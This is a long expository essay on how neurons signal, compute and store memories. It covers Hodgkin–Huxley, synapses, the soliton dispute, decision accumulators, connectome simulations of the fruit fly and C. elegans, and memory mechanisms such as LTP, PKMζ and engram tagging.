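Hodgkin and Huxley claimed less for their equations than their admirers sometimes do. They called the equations an empirical description of how the membrane's permeability changes, and thought that quite different equations might have worked equally well. Their calculated exchange of potassium was too large, and they could not satisfactorily explain why. They did conclude that fairly simple permeability changes were "a sufficient explanation" of the phenomena they had modelled. How ions crossed the membrane was still unknown, and according to *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*, none of their papers referred to ion channels.

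In 1976 Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann sealed a fine glass pipette against a small patch of membrane and recorded currents of a few trillionths of an ampere through single channels, which open and close at random. Researchers later showed that adding together many such records from sodium channels gives the smooth form of the current in a whole axon. Roderick MacKinnon and his colleagues worked out the structure of a potassium channel in 1998. The four particles in Hodgkin and Huxley's model were also a good guess. Peyrard points out that, in simulations of a voltage-gated potassium channel, four voltage-sensing parts must all be in position before the pore can open.

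### Across the synapse

In 1921 Otto Loewi stimulated the nerve that slows a frog's heart, then transferred fluid from that heart to a second one. The second heart also slowed, because the nerve had released a chemical into the fluid. Most synapses in the brain also use chemicals to signal, including those a person uses to reach for a cup.

When a spike arrives at the end of a fibre, the change in voltage opens calcium channels. Calcium is about ten thousand times more concentrated outside the cell than inside, so it rushes in. The transmitter is stored in tiny sacs called vesicles, some of them already docked at the membrane. Calcium binds to a sensor protein, and other proteins pull the vesicle and cell membranes together until they fuse. The vesicle then empties into the gap between the cells, which is only a few tens of nanometres wide.

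A typical excitatory synapse in the brain releases the transmitter glutamate, which crosses the gap in a small fraction of a millisecond and binds to receptors on the next cell. Many of these receptors are channels that open to let in positive ions, mainly sodium. The resulting voltage shift is often less than a millivolt, much too small to cause a spike. Proteins in nearby cells clear the glutamate away. Other synapses release the transmitter GABA, which usually opens chloride channels and holds the voltage below the threshold for a spike.

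A neuron in the cortex may have thousands of synapses. Voltage shifts that arrive close together add up as they spread through the cell towards the start of its axon, where sodium channels are dense. If the sum there crosses the threshold, the cell fires. An inhibitory synapse can cancel excitation from further out on the same branch, and some branches produce local spikes of their own, so the inputs don't simply add up. Transmission is also unreliable, because at many synapses in the cortex a spike often releases no transmitter. Experience also changes how strongly one cell affects another, which is central to most theories of memory.

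### Slower signals, direct junctions and glia

Glutamate and GABA mostly act within milliseconds, but neuromodulators such as dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline act for seconds or minutes and reach many cells at once. Cells often release them from points along the fibre that do not face any one target, so they drift through the fluid between cells. Most of their receptors start a series of chemical reactions inside the cell rather than acting as channels themselves. These reactions may, for instance, close some of the cell's potassium channels, so that an input that used to produce one spike now produces several.

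Neurons also release peptides, short chains of amino acids such as oxytocin and the endorphins. They store these in larger vesicles and usually need a burst of spikes to release them. Peptides can travel further than glutamate because cells do not take them back up as quickly. Adenosine, another modulator, builds up while a person is awake and reduces transmitter release at many synapses. Caffeine blocks its receptors.

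Some neurons communicate without a transmitter. Channels called gap junctions connect the inside of one cell to the inside of the next, and current flows through them almost without delay, usually in either direction. They are common between certain inhibitory cells in the cortex, where they help neighbouring cells fire together.

The brain also contains roughly as many supporting cells, or glia, as neurons. Some glia make myelin. Astrocytes, another type, surround many synapses, remove glutamate and take up the potassium that neurons release when they spike. Without this, neurons would soon fire uncontrollably or not at all. Astrocytes also respond to transmitters with slow waves of calcium, and they can release chemicals that affect neurons. Researchers have disagreed for decades about how often astrocytes release these chemicals in a healthy brain. The narrow claim about brain signalling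 includes the chemicals that glia release, but only the wide claim includes their work of insulating neurons and clearing away glutamate and potassium.

### Is the nerve pulse a mechanical wave?

A spike also changes the shape and temperature of the fibre, and the Hodgkin–Huxley equation describes neither change. In *On soliton propagation in biomembranes and nerves*, Heimburg and Jackson (2005) proposed that the pulse is a kind of sound wave in the membrane.

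Lipid membranes can melt from an ordered gel to a disordered fluid, some of them at temperatures not far below body temperature. Near this transition the membrane becomes easier to compress, so the speed of sound in it depends on its density. *The thermodynamic soliton theory of the nervous impulse and possible medical implications* (2022) gives the relation as c² = c₀² + pΔρ + qΔρ², where c is the speed of sound, c₀ its value in the undisturbed membrane, Δρ the change in density, and p and q constants. A pulse normally spreads out as it travels because its component waves move at different speeds. Heimburg and Jackson calculated that the dependence on density can exactly offset this spreading, leaving a single stable hump called a soliton. In a nerve, the soliton would be a short, thicker region of gel moving through fluid membrane, with the voltage change as a by-product. It would give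 off heat as it formed and take the heat back as it melted.

There is good evidence for the changes in thickness and heat. *The mechanical properties of nerves, the size of the action potential* (Heimburg, 2024) reviews measurements in which squid and lobster axons thicken by up to about a nanometre, a fifth of the thickness of a membrane. *Full-field interferometric imaging of propagating action potentials* (Ling, Boyle and colleagues, 2018) reports filmed movements of up to three nanometres across whole cells. Nerves also warm very slightly as the voltage rises and cool again as it falls, with almost no heat left over. Hodgkin found the heat puzzling, and Heimburg stresses this pattern because current flowing through a resistance should waste energy as heat, and because the heat released during warming is greater than the electrical energy stored on the membrane.

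Defenders of the electrical account accept the measurements but think the voltage drives the movement. The charges on the two faces of a membrane attract each other and squeeze it, and a spike changes the force. *Mechanical Surface Waves Accompany Action Potential Propagation* (El Hady and Machta, 2014) presents a model of this process that reproduces the size and shape of the movement in squid axons. The match is less impressive than the prediction of 18.8 metres per second, because nobody had measured the stiffness of the axon's surface accurately and El Hady and Machta had to choose a plausible value.

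They also argue that the Hodgkin–Huxley account already implies heating followed by cooling. Sodium rushing in discharges the membrane, which releases its stored energy as heat. Potassium flowing out then recharges the membrane, which takes up heat from the surroundings. The amount of heat is harder to explain, because the simplest calculation gives too little. El Hady and Machta add a similar amount from the stretching of the membrane. Peyrard cites a fuller calculation that includes the charged layers of water beside the membrane to argue that the heat is probably electrical in origin. Holland and colleagues still hold that only the thermodynamic view accounts for the temperature changes quantitatively. The heat seems to be the soliton theorists' best evidence, but it does not show that a mechanical wave comes first.

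The timing of the electrical pulse and the change in a nerve fibre's shape may show which causes the other. In a crayfish axon, the fibre began to change shape 250 microseconds after the pulse arrived, and the change lasted longer than the pulse. Peyrard considers this the strongest objection to the soliton model, because the mechanical change can't cause a pulse that arrives before it. Heimburg points to other recordings in which voltage and thickness rise and fall together. Even if those recordings are more accurate, they don't show that the mechanical change causes the electrical one.

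The soliton model has other difficulties. It needs the membrane to be close to melting, but *Adiabatic evolution of solitons embedded on lipid membranes* (2024), which develops the model, acknowledges that nobody has reported such a transition near body temperature in an axon's membrane. Hodgkin and Katz recorded spikes in squid axons from −1 to 40 °C and found gradual changes with no break at any particular temperature. In *On the action potential as a propagating density pulse*, Heimburg and Jackson admit that friction should damp the pulse and that their model leaves it out. An electrical spike doesn't fade this way because each stretch of membrane renews it from its own store of ions. Finally, the pufferfish poison tetrodotoxin stops spikes by plugging sodium channels, which is hard to explain if the signal is a wave in the lipids and the currents are secondary.

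Colliding nerve pulses is a much less decisive test of whether they are electrical spikes or solitons than it first seemed. Two electrical spikes that meet head-on should cancel, because each runs into the refractory membrane behind the other, whereas two solitons should pass through each other. *Penetration of action potentials during collision* (2014) reports pulses passing through each other in the nerve cords of earthworms and lobsters. Other researchers repeated the experiment and saw only cancellation, and the two sides then disputed each other's methods. *Proposed tests of the soliton wave model of action potentials* (2018) concludes that the balance of evidence favours Hodgkin and Huxley, but calls for tests in single neurons. *Collision of two action potentials in a single excitable cell* (2017) reports that no pulses got through when they collided inside one cell, but adds that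 some acoustic pulses might cancel too. Peyrard notes that the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, with certain constants, also allow spikes to pass through each other.

Most of this evidence favours the view that the nerve signal is an electrical pulse that drives a mechanical wave. Engelbrecht, Tamm and Peets (2026), in *On phenomenology of physical effects in axons*, build their models on that assumption, though they grant that the coupling between the two is not fully understood. The wave might still affect signalling. *Axonal Computations* describes growing evidence that mechanical forces influence some sodium and potassium channels. This influence could also help to explain why ultrasound can excite neurons, which Heimburg cites in support of his own view. If Heimburg and Jackson were right, the narrow claim would have to change, because voltage would no longer be the main signal within a cell.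 The wide claim would still hold, since melting lipids and sound waves are ordinary physics.

### What is still open about single cells

Few physiologists doubt that ions moving through channels produce the spike or that transmitters carry signals across most synapses, but predicting what a particular neuron will do is harder. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations applied to one kind of axon, isolated from the animal, with two main types of channel. Neurons in the mammalian brain have many more types. Different mixtures of channels can produce nearly the same firing, so researchers cannot tell which channels a cell has by recording its spikes.

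The branches that receive signals are also hard to study. Xu, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-photon 3D imaging of optically stimulated neural activity at 100 Hz*, explain that the relevant events occupy less than a thousandth of a millimetre and last only milliseconds, which is too fast for conventional two-photon microscopes. Their own microscope images a whole volume of tissue, but still only once every ten milliseconds.

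None of this suggests that a cause is missing. When experimenters repeatedly inject the same fluctuating current into a neuron in a slice of cortex, it fires at nearly the same moments each time, and random channel openings are an obvious source of the remaining variation. But nobody has yet recorded every input to a single neuron in an animal that is recognising a smell or making a decision, and checked whether those inputs account for every spike.

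## From signals to perception, decision and movement

How a brain recognises things and makes choices depends on how its cells connect, so following a signal across one synapse does not show how it does either. A few cells are enough to show the principle.

### How threshold cells compute

A cell that fires only when its inputs pass a threshold can work as a logic gate, the basic component of a computer. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated the fruit fly's brain with very simple neurons of this kind in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. Each neuron rests at −52 mV and fires at −45 mV, so its inputs have to raise its voltage by 7 mV. A spike from another cell raises the voltage for about 9 ms before the effect fades. In their equations, the peak rise is about 0.043 mV for every synapse between the two cells.

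Suppose cells A and B each make 100 synapses onto cell C. A spike from one of them raises C's voltage by 4.3 mV, which is too little to make C fire. Two simultaneous spikes are enough, so C fires only if A *and* B do. With 200 synapses each, a single spike is enough, so C fires if A *or* B does. If B inhibits C instead, C's firing can signal that A has fired and B has not.

No single cell of this kind can signal that exactly one of A and B has fired, because if each input is strong enough to make the cell fire alone, the two together must be too. Three cells can do it if A and B each excite an "or" cell and an "and" cell. The "or" cell excites an output cell through 200 synapses, and the "and" cell inhibits it through another 200.

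| A | B | "Or" cell | "And" cell | Output cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| silent | silent | silent | silent | silent |
| fires | silent | fires | silent | fires |
| silent | fires | fires | silent | fires |
| fires | fires | fires | fires | silent |

When A and B both fire, the "and" cell spikes about 3 ms after the "or" cell. The output cell needs more than 4 ms to reach its threshold, so the inhibition arrives in time.

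In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that networks of threshold cells can compute any logical function of yes-or-no inputs. The cells can be identical, because the number and type of synapses between them determine which function the network computes.

### Adding up evidence until there is enough

Neurons are noisier than logic gates, and the things an animal has to judge are often ambiguous. An animal can compensate by adding up evidence over time. Neuroscientists study this with a screen of moving dots, some of which drift together to the left or right while the rest move at random. The viewer has to say which way the first group is drifting.

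Suppose that some cells fire more for rightward motion and others for leftward motion. Every 10 ms, an accumulator takes the difference between the two groups and adds it to a running total. When the dots drift right, the difference averages +0.1, but it also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, so a single sample points the right way only 54% of the time. A total of +10 triggers the choice "right", and −10 triggers "left". The chance of a correct choice is approximately:

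P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2μB/σ²))

Here μ is the average sample, B is the bound (the total that triggers a choice) and σ is the standard deviation. With these numbers P is about 88%, and a decision takes about 0.8 seconds on average. Doubling the bound raises P to 98%, but decisions take about two seconds. Doubling the strength of the motion also gives 98%, in half a second.

Some cells in the monkey brain behave rather like this accumulator. Shadlen and Newsome (1996), in *Motion perception*, recorded from LIP, an area that helps direct the eyes, while monkeys judged moving dots. Later recordings showed that LIP activity reaches about the same level just before the eyes move, whether the motion is strong or weak, as expected if a bound ends the decision.

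### Stimulating perception and choice

Recordings cannot show that this activity causes the choice, so William Newsome and his colleagues changed the activity directly, in experiments they published in 1990. They worked in MT, a visual area where neighbouring cells respond to similar directions of motion, so a weak current from an electrode excites a cluster of cells that share a preferred direction. Monkeys watched the dots and reported their direction, and on some unpredictable trials the experimenters switched on the current during the motion. The monkeys then chose the cluster's preferred direction more often, as if extra dots were drifting that way. The effect was clear at about half the sites, and nearly always in the predicted direction. The monkeys gained nothing by following the current, because their reward depended on the dots' motion. The group had also found that destroying MT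 cells with a chemical made monkeys worse at the task.

In a later version of the experiment, the monkeys could answer whenever they were ready. Stimulating MT sped up choices of the direction the stimulated neurons preferred and slowed choices of the opposite one. An accumulator would produce both effects, because the extra spikes push the total towards one bound and away from the other. Stimulating LIP also changed the monkeys' choices and their timing. However, other researchers have silenced LIP with little effect on accuracy, so the evidence may be added up elsewhere, or in several places.

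An electrode excites whatever cells lie near its tip, but holographic stimulation is much more selective. Experimenters give neurons a light-sensitive protein and shape a laser beam so that it strikes chosen cells and largely misses their neighbours. In 2019 two groups used this method on mice that had learned to lick for water when they saw one striped pattern but not another. *Conceptual framework for neuronal ensemble identification and manipulation related to behavior* reviews this work. Activating 10 to 30 cells that normally responded to the rewarded pattern could make the mice lick with no pattern on the screen. In some cases fewer cells were enough because of pattern completion. *Identifying properties of pattern completion neurons in a computational model* describes this effect, in which stimulating a few neurons can activate a group of tens that usually fire together.

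Mice can learn to report almost any stimulation of the cortex, so licking does not prove that a mouse's brain was doing what it does when the mouse sees stripes. *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* describes mice that learned to respond when a laser activated arbitrary cells in the area that receives signals from the whiskers. They could detect the activation of about 14 cells, did no better when more than about 37 were activated, and needed fewer cells with practice.

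Brain activity itself provides better evidence. In *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope*, experimenters trained a computer program to tell from a mouse's brain activity which of four stripe orientations it was viewing. They then stimulated cells that prefer the same orientation, without showing the mouse anything, and the program could classify the resulting activity too. *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* extends this to illusory contours, which are edges that people see where the image has none. Stimulating the cells that respond to such an edge recreated much of the usual activity without any image. These results show that a few cells can trigger both the brain activity and the behaviour that normally accompany seeing, but they don't establish whether the mouse experiences anything.

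### Decoding silent speech

Ethics rules out most such experiments on people, but some paralysed patients have electrodes in the brain that let them communicate through a computer. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings from the motor cortex of four such people while they tried to speak or only imagined speaking. Imagined words produced a weaker version of the activity seen with attempted words. The computer decoded imagined sentences from a 125,000-word vocabulary with up to 74% accuracy. It could also detect numbers when participants silently counted shapes on a screen, although nobody had told them to use inner speech.

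In a brain-scanning study, *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, Cohen and Zhang (2026) asked eight people to repeat syllables in their heads, either softly or loudly, and found more activity in speech motor areas for the louder ones. Louder inner speech may also take more effort, which could explain some of the difference.

Decoding is weaker evidence than stimulation. A decoder needs only activity that varies with the words, and the brain may choose those words elsewhere. People also think a good deal without words. Still, an unspoken thought left a physical trace detailed enough for a machine to turn much of the thought into text.

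### Running a fly's brain from its wiring diagram

Each of these experiments tests a few of the steps from signals to movement. A harder test is to copy a whole nervous system and see whether the copy behaves like the animal. This has become possible for the fruit fly because researchers have mapped its connectome, the complete diagram of its neurons and the synapses between them.

Shiu and colleagues' model of the fly brain has 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses. The connectome determines which cells connect and by how many synapses, and each cell's predicted transmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits others. The only free parameter was the strength per synapse. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing cells, the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube) fired every time. After they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in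 only 1 of 100 networks.

They also tested the model on real flies. It predicted that activating 11 of 106 cell types would make a fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of the 11 did when the experimenters activated them with light. Only four of the other 95 did. Across all 164 predictions they could test, 91% were correct. This somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because most cell types have nothing to do with the proboscis and a prediction of "no effect" is usually right. Excluding the tests of these 106 cell types, 84% of predictions were correct.

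Two groups of touch-sensitive cells in the fly's antenna connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the group with 103 synapses would drive the neuron strongly, and experiments in flies found the same. The other group probably has a weaker effect because it also excites three cells that inhibit the neuron.

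The model's mistakes had identifiable causes too. Its neurons do not fire until something excites them, so it cannot show the effect of one inhibitory cell suppressing another. It also leaves out peptides. It wrongly predicted that a cell type called Usnea would have no effect on feeding. When the experimenters blocked Usnea's ability to process peptides, the flies behaved as if the cell had been silent.

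### Giving the brain a body

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. It had connected his brain model to a simulated body, which walked to food, groomed itself and ate. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more limited result, in which a handful of the model's neurons control the body's direction and speed, while separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The model's visual activity had little effect on behaviour, and the company called it "somewhat 'decorative'". The company also said that the result did not prove that structure alone is enough for everything a fly does.

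A trained controller can make a simulated body move realistically with almost any brain model. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), an artificial network trained on the movements of real flies can make a simulated body both walk and fly. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a simulated fly's body to the 302-neuron connectome of the worm *C. elegans*. They trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's six legs, and the fly walked very realistically. They concluded that a model can reproduce behaviour without any biological accuracy, and that a randomly connected network would have done just as well, although their reviewers pointed out that they had not tried one. Shiu conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that Eon's fly was "not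 a full blown copy".

Two groups have since tried to do without trained controllers, using connectomes that include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) tested 15 pathways with known functions in the fly. Seven worked as expected. One that failed connects the neuron that triggers an escape jump to the motor neuron for the jump. In a real fly, gap junctions carry most of this signal, but the connectome does not include them. When Minnick and colleagues added a connection to replace them, the motor neuron fired. In a simulated body, their fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources, compared with 18% when they rewired the network at random.

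In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt the simulation and traced the navigation to a rule the programmers had written by hand, so the result was a smaller success for the wiring diagram than it had seemed. The rule slowed the legs on the side with the stronger smell. The network contributed only a single number, which set how attractive the smell was. With the rule off, the rebuilt fly did no better than a random walk. With the rule on and the number held constant, the real, shuffled and damaged networks reached 23.5, 22.9 and 24.8 sources. The rebuild did not match the original score even with the real network, so it may differ in other ways, but it does show that a simulated body can behave successfully while its brain network contributes little.

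Muñoz Arias also ran the connectomes of a female and a male fly in simulated bodies. Both flies extended the proboscis in response to sugar on the mouthparts, and their legs resisted a push. The legs still resisted under 39 of 40 changes to the simulated muscles and motors. Single legs produced a stepping rhythm, but only when the model used average firing rates instead of individual spikes. Neither fly could walk on six legs or stay upright in the air without an engineered controller. The likely reasons are that synapse counts do not reveal synaptic strength, the model omits neuromodulators and most gap junctions, and the simulated body is inaccurate. Nobody has yet shown that filling these gaps in knowledge would make the fly walk.

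### What the worm's wiring leaves out

Researchers can check a wiring diagram more directly in *C. elegans*, whose connectome they have had for decades. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time with light and watched which others responded. Across 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head, and found a reliable effect in 6% of the pairs tested.

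They compared the sizes of the responses with the predictions of a model built from the wiring. The model did worse than guessing the average response for every pair. Some directly connected neurons had no measurable effect on each other, while others responded strongly with hardly any wiring between them. Adjusting the strength and sign of every connection to fit the data improved the match, but it remained poor.

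Some of the missing signals travel as peptides through the fluid between cells. A neuron called RID has few outgoing synapses, yet activating it excited several cells that have receptors for its peptides. In mutant worms that cannot release peptides normally, those responses shrank or disappeared, and the wiring diagram predicted the worms' activity somewhat better. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) maps this second, wireless network. These findings are evidence that the wiring diagram leaves out some of the signalling. Since even the narrow claim about brain signalling covers peptides, they are not evidence that the brain needs anything beyond signalling.

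Randi and colleagues had to hold the worms still, and their genetically altered worms were less active than normal ones, so the method may explain some of the mismatch between the wiring and the effects they measured. But their map of how each neuron affects the others predicted the spontaneous activity of other worms better than the wiring did, so it evidently contains information that anatomy alone does not provide.

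### Thirty neurons and many solutions

Even a complete list of a circuit's connections and their strengths might not explain how it works. Crabs and lobsters have a cluster of about 30 neurons, the stomatogastric ganglion, that drives rhythmic movements of the stomach. Physiologists have studied it for half a century and know its wiring well. The strengths of its channels and synapses differ several-fold between healthy animals with nearly the same rhythm.

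In 2004 Eve Marder's group simulated about 20 million versions of a simplified three-cell circuit from this ganglion, each with different settings. More than 400,000 produced a rhythm like the real one, some with very different mixtures of channels and synapses. As with a single cell's spikes, nobody can infer the settings from the rhythm. Averaging measurements from many animals may not help, since the average of several working circuits can be one that fails. Neuromodulators also change the settings, so the same 30 cells can produce several rhythms.

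Ordinary ionic currents produce the rhythm in every working version of the circuit, so none of this implies a causal gap. It does suggest that there may be no single explanation, at the level of channels, of how the circuit works.

### Is a working simulation an explanation?

Mace and colleagues argue that even a simulation that reproduced a worm's every brain state and movement would not explain its behaviour, because a simulation shows only how a system *might* work. To explain the behaviour, researchers would still have to extract principles that people can understand and test them on real animals. Mace and colleagues point out that biologists know the make-up of the worm's nervous system in great detail but still have a poor account of how it produces behaviour. They suspect that it may be impossible to infer what a nervous system does from its parts alone.

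They also give the reductionist's reply that neuroscientists have barely begun to uncover the brain's basic mechanisms, so their failures so far are weak evidence against the method. On this view, researchers studying the worm still need a full map of how each neuron affects the others while the animal is active. Randi and colleagues have started one.

Work on the fly supports this reply up to a point. Minnick's escape pathway failed because it lacked a known type of junction, and the motor neuron fired once the model had a substitute. But the digital sphinx supports Mace and colleagues, since it walked convincingly without explaining anything. Unlike the sphinx, Shiu's model correctly predicted what would happen when experimenters activated or silenced particular cells. A model that does this explains at least part of what it simulates, even if it produces no movement.

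More data would not answer every part of the objection, though. Someone who knew every setting of one crab's stomach circuit could simulate it perfectly without knowing what it shares with all the other circuits that produce the same rhythm. To learn that, they would need a general description of the circuit, which measuring more channels would not provide by itself.

Even without such a description, if a simulation built only from measured biophysics behaved like the animal and responded to every intervention in the same way, that would be strong evidence that known processes are enough to produce the animal's behaviour. Nobody has built such a simulation for any animal.

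## Where memories are kept: synapses, groups of cells and molecules

A fly is born with the wiring that makes it extend its proboscis when it tastes sugar, but the woman at breakfast remembers a kitchen because her brain changed when she was a child and the change has lasted for decades. No single signal between neurons lasts that long. Lasting memories also don't seem to depend on signals constantly going round a circuit, like someone repeating a phone number to remember it, because patients' memories survive when surgeons bring the brain's electrical activity almost to a stop.

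### Memory after electrical silence

Surgeons sometimes have to stop a patient's circulation to repair the large artery that leaves the heart. They first cool the brain to protect it, often to below 20 °C. As the brain cools, the electrical activity that an electroencephalogram (EEG) picks up from the scalp fades and then stops, at an average of 17.5 °C according to *Brief review on systematic hypothermia for the protection of central nervous system*. After rewarming, patients still have their long-term memories. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, take this as evidence that such memories do not need continuous activity across the brain, since even a short pause would otherwise erase them.

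Cooling doesn't always silence the brain completely. *Hypothermia during Surgical Treatment of Type A Aortic Dissection* notes that at least three-quarters of patients still show some EEG activity at 20 °C, and that silencing the EEG in more than 95% of patients took cooling to 12.7 °C. *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* reports slow waves during the arrest in three of the nine patients with usable recordings. A scalp EEG can also miss faint activity deep in the brain. Still, a few slow waves could hardly preserve a lifetime of detailed memories, and nobody has reported that patients with flat recordings wake up with those memories erased.

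Experiments with drugs suggest that a memory takes time to reach this stable form. Animals form memories poorly if a drug stops their cells from making proteins during training or soon after. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues cite work in which the same treatment six or more days later did not affect recall.

The narrow claim about brain signalling is therefore false for stored memories, but the wide claim, which includes the brain's structure, is unaffected. Theories that place long-term memory in the brain's electric fields have the same problem as the narrow claim, because cooling stops the activity that produces those fields.

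### How a synapse can learn

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them grows stronger. The threshold cells in the simulated fly brain show how this could store an association. Each needs an extra 7 mV to fire, and 100 synapses supply 4.3 mV. Suppose, unrealistically, that a single cell stands for the smell of coffee and makes 100 synapses onto a cell that stands for the kitchen. At first the smell cannot fire the kitchen cell. When the child smells coffee in the kitchen, the sight of the room fires the kitchen cell while the coffee cell is active. If this strengthens each synapse by two-thirds, together they supply 7.2 mV, and the smell alone can then fire the kitchen cell.

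Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo reported this kind of strengthening in 1973. They sent bursts of rapid pulses into the hippocampus of anaesthetised rabbits. (The hippocampus lies deep in the temporal lobe, and people who lose it can no longer form new memories of events.) For hours afterwards, single test pulses produced larger responses than before. Physiologists call this long-term potentiation, or LTP, and it can last for at least a year.

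*Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) reviews how synaptic plasticity works. The best-known form depends on the NMDA receptor, a channel that opens only when two conditions are met together. Glutamate must bind to it, which means the sending cell has just fired, and the receiving cell's voltage must already have risen, which unblocks the channel. Calcium then enters and starts reactions that strengthen the synapse, for example by adding glutamate receptors. Synapses where only one condition is met do not change. Other patterns of calcium weaken a synapse, an effect called long-term depression.

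Many experiments show that blocking LTP also blocks learning. This doesn't prove that synapses store memories, because a synapse may have to change during learning without being where the memory stays. A 2014 experiment tested storage more directly. The experimenters gave animals electric shocks while using light to stimulate nerve fibres that carry sound signals to the amygdala, a region involved in fear. Afterwards, stimulating the fibres alone frightened the animals. A pattern of stimulation that weakens synapses removed the fear, and one that strengthens them restored it. Abraham and colleagues point out that the memory might still have been somewhere else, with the weakened fibres unable to reach it. No one has clearly created a memory just by adjusting synapses in an animal that never had the experience.

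Timing is another problem for synaptic storage, and one of several objections that Cook (2026) lists in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate*. Two cells have to fire within about 40 to 60 milliseconds of each other to change the synapse between them, yet animals can learn to connect events that are hours apart. A process called synaptic tagging may be part of the answer. Weak stimulation leaves a temporary chemical tag on a synapse, which can then capture proteins that the cell makes in response to strong stimulation elsewhere, even hours later. This explains how a strong experience can make the memory of a weak one last, but it doesn't fully explain how an animal learns that the first event predicts the second.

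### How a synapse outlasts its molecules

Most synaptic proteins have half-lives of only two to five days. Even at five days, practically none of the original molecules would be left after a year, which is 73 half-lives. Many dendritic spines, the tiny bumps on a neuron's branches where most excitatory synapses sit, are short-lived too. In one part of the mouse hippocampus, spines last one to two weeks on average, though many in the cortex last much longer.

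Francis Crick suggested a solution in 1984. In his proposal, a synaptic protein can be switched on or off, and copies that are already on activate any new copies that arrive. The synapse would then stay in whichever state most of its copies are in, even after every molecule has been replaced.

Todd Sacktor, André Fenton and their colleagues think they have found two proteins that do something similar. The first, PKMζ, is an enzyme that strengthens synapses and, unlike most enzymes of its family, stays active without a continuing signal. According to Scientific American's *Brain Scientists Finally Discover the Glue that Makes Memories Stick*, a neuron has around 10,000 synapses and learning strengthens only a few per cent of them, so PKMζ has to be guided to the right ones. The second protein, KIBRA, seems to do this. It collects at strengthened synapses and binds PKMζ, and Fenton told The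 Transmitter that the bond protects both proteins from being broken down.

A single pair of these proteins would eventually separate, and the loose PKMζ would soon degrade. In *PKMζ-KIBRA interactions, molecular turnover, and memory*, Hsieh, Cano and colleagues (2026) argue that the pairs join into clusters of six or more molecules. When one molecule in a cluster degrades, the others hold its place until a new one binds. To test this, they trained mice to avoid part of a rotating arena where they received shocks. Four weeks later, they injected some of the mice with the drug ζ-stat, which should stop the pairs from joining. Two days after that, when the drug had cleared, these mice no longer avoided the shock zone, while untreated mice did. The drug therefore had a lasting effect and did not just interfere with recall while it was present. However, each group had only five mice. The clusters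 are also predictions from a computer model and from AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and nobody has yet seen one in a synapse.

The case for PKMζ already faced a serious objection, because mice bred without it still show LTP in the hippocampus and learn their way around. Sacktor's group replied that a related enzyme, PKCι/λ, takes over. Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues tested this in *PKMζ-PKCι/λ double-knockout* by removing both enzymes. In mice that had lost only PKMζ, PKCι/λ rose to about four times its normal level. Mice without either enzyme in the hippocampus learned to avoid the shock zone within a session as well as the others did, but hardly remembered it the next day. In slices of their brains, LTP faded after an hour or two.

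This is good evidence that the mouse hippocampus needs one of these enzymes to keep a spatial memory. It is unknown whether the same mechanism can preserve a memory for decades, or in the human cortex. *From Synapses to Circuits, the Role of KIBRA and the WWC Family* describes mice whose spatial memory suffered when they had about two and a half times the usual amount of KIBRA.

### Tagging the cells that hold a memory

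A strengthened synapse could store a link between two cells, but a memory of a kitchen must involve a great many cells. The psychologist Karl Lashley spent years cutting out parts of rats' brains to find where memories were. He failed, and concluded that memories were spread throughout the cortex. Neuroscientists can now identify individual cells that were active while an animal learned something. Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu (2014), in *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*, describe how they did it in mice.

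1. Strong activity switches on a gene called *c-fos* in a neuron within minutes. The mice carried an added gene that switches on at the same time and makes a protein called tTA.
2. A virus delivered a second gene to the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that helps to tell similar places apart. This gene produces a light-sensitive channel, but only in cells that contain tTA. A drug in the food, doxycycline, prevents tTA from working.
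3. The experimenters took away the drug, put each mouse in a box and gave it shocks to the feet. Cells that were active during this experience, about 6% of the cells in the area, made the channel. The drug then went back into the food, so that later experiences would tag no more cells.
4. The next day they put the mouse in a different box, where it had never had a shock, and shone blue light into the dentate gyrus through an optical fibre. The mouse froze, as mice do when they are frightened.

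Light did not cause freezing in mice that had explored the box without shocks, or in mice whose tagged cells made a glowing protein but no channel. A third group had cells tagged in a harmless box and then received shocks in a different box. These mice had a fearful memory, but light did not make them freeze because it activated the cells for the harmless box.

The group then used the method to give mice a memory of something that had not happened (Ramirez, Liu and colleagues, 2013, *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*). They tagged the cells that were active while a mouse explored a harmless box, A. Next they put the mouse in box B and gave it shocks while using light to reactivate the cells tagged in A. Back in box A, the mouse froze, although it had never been shocked there. It didn't freeze in a third box, so it had not become afraid of everything. The false memory and a real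 one also activated similar proportions of cells in the amygdala.

The method failed in CA1, another part of the hippocampus, where a single experience tags 40–70% of the cells. Activating that many at once probably doesn't reproduce any particular pattern.

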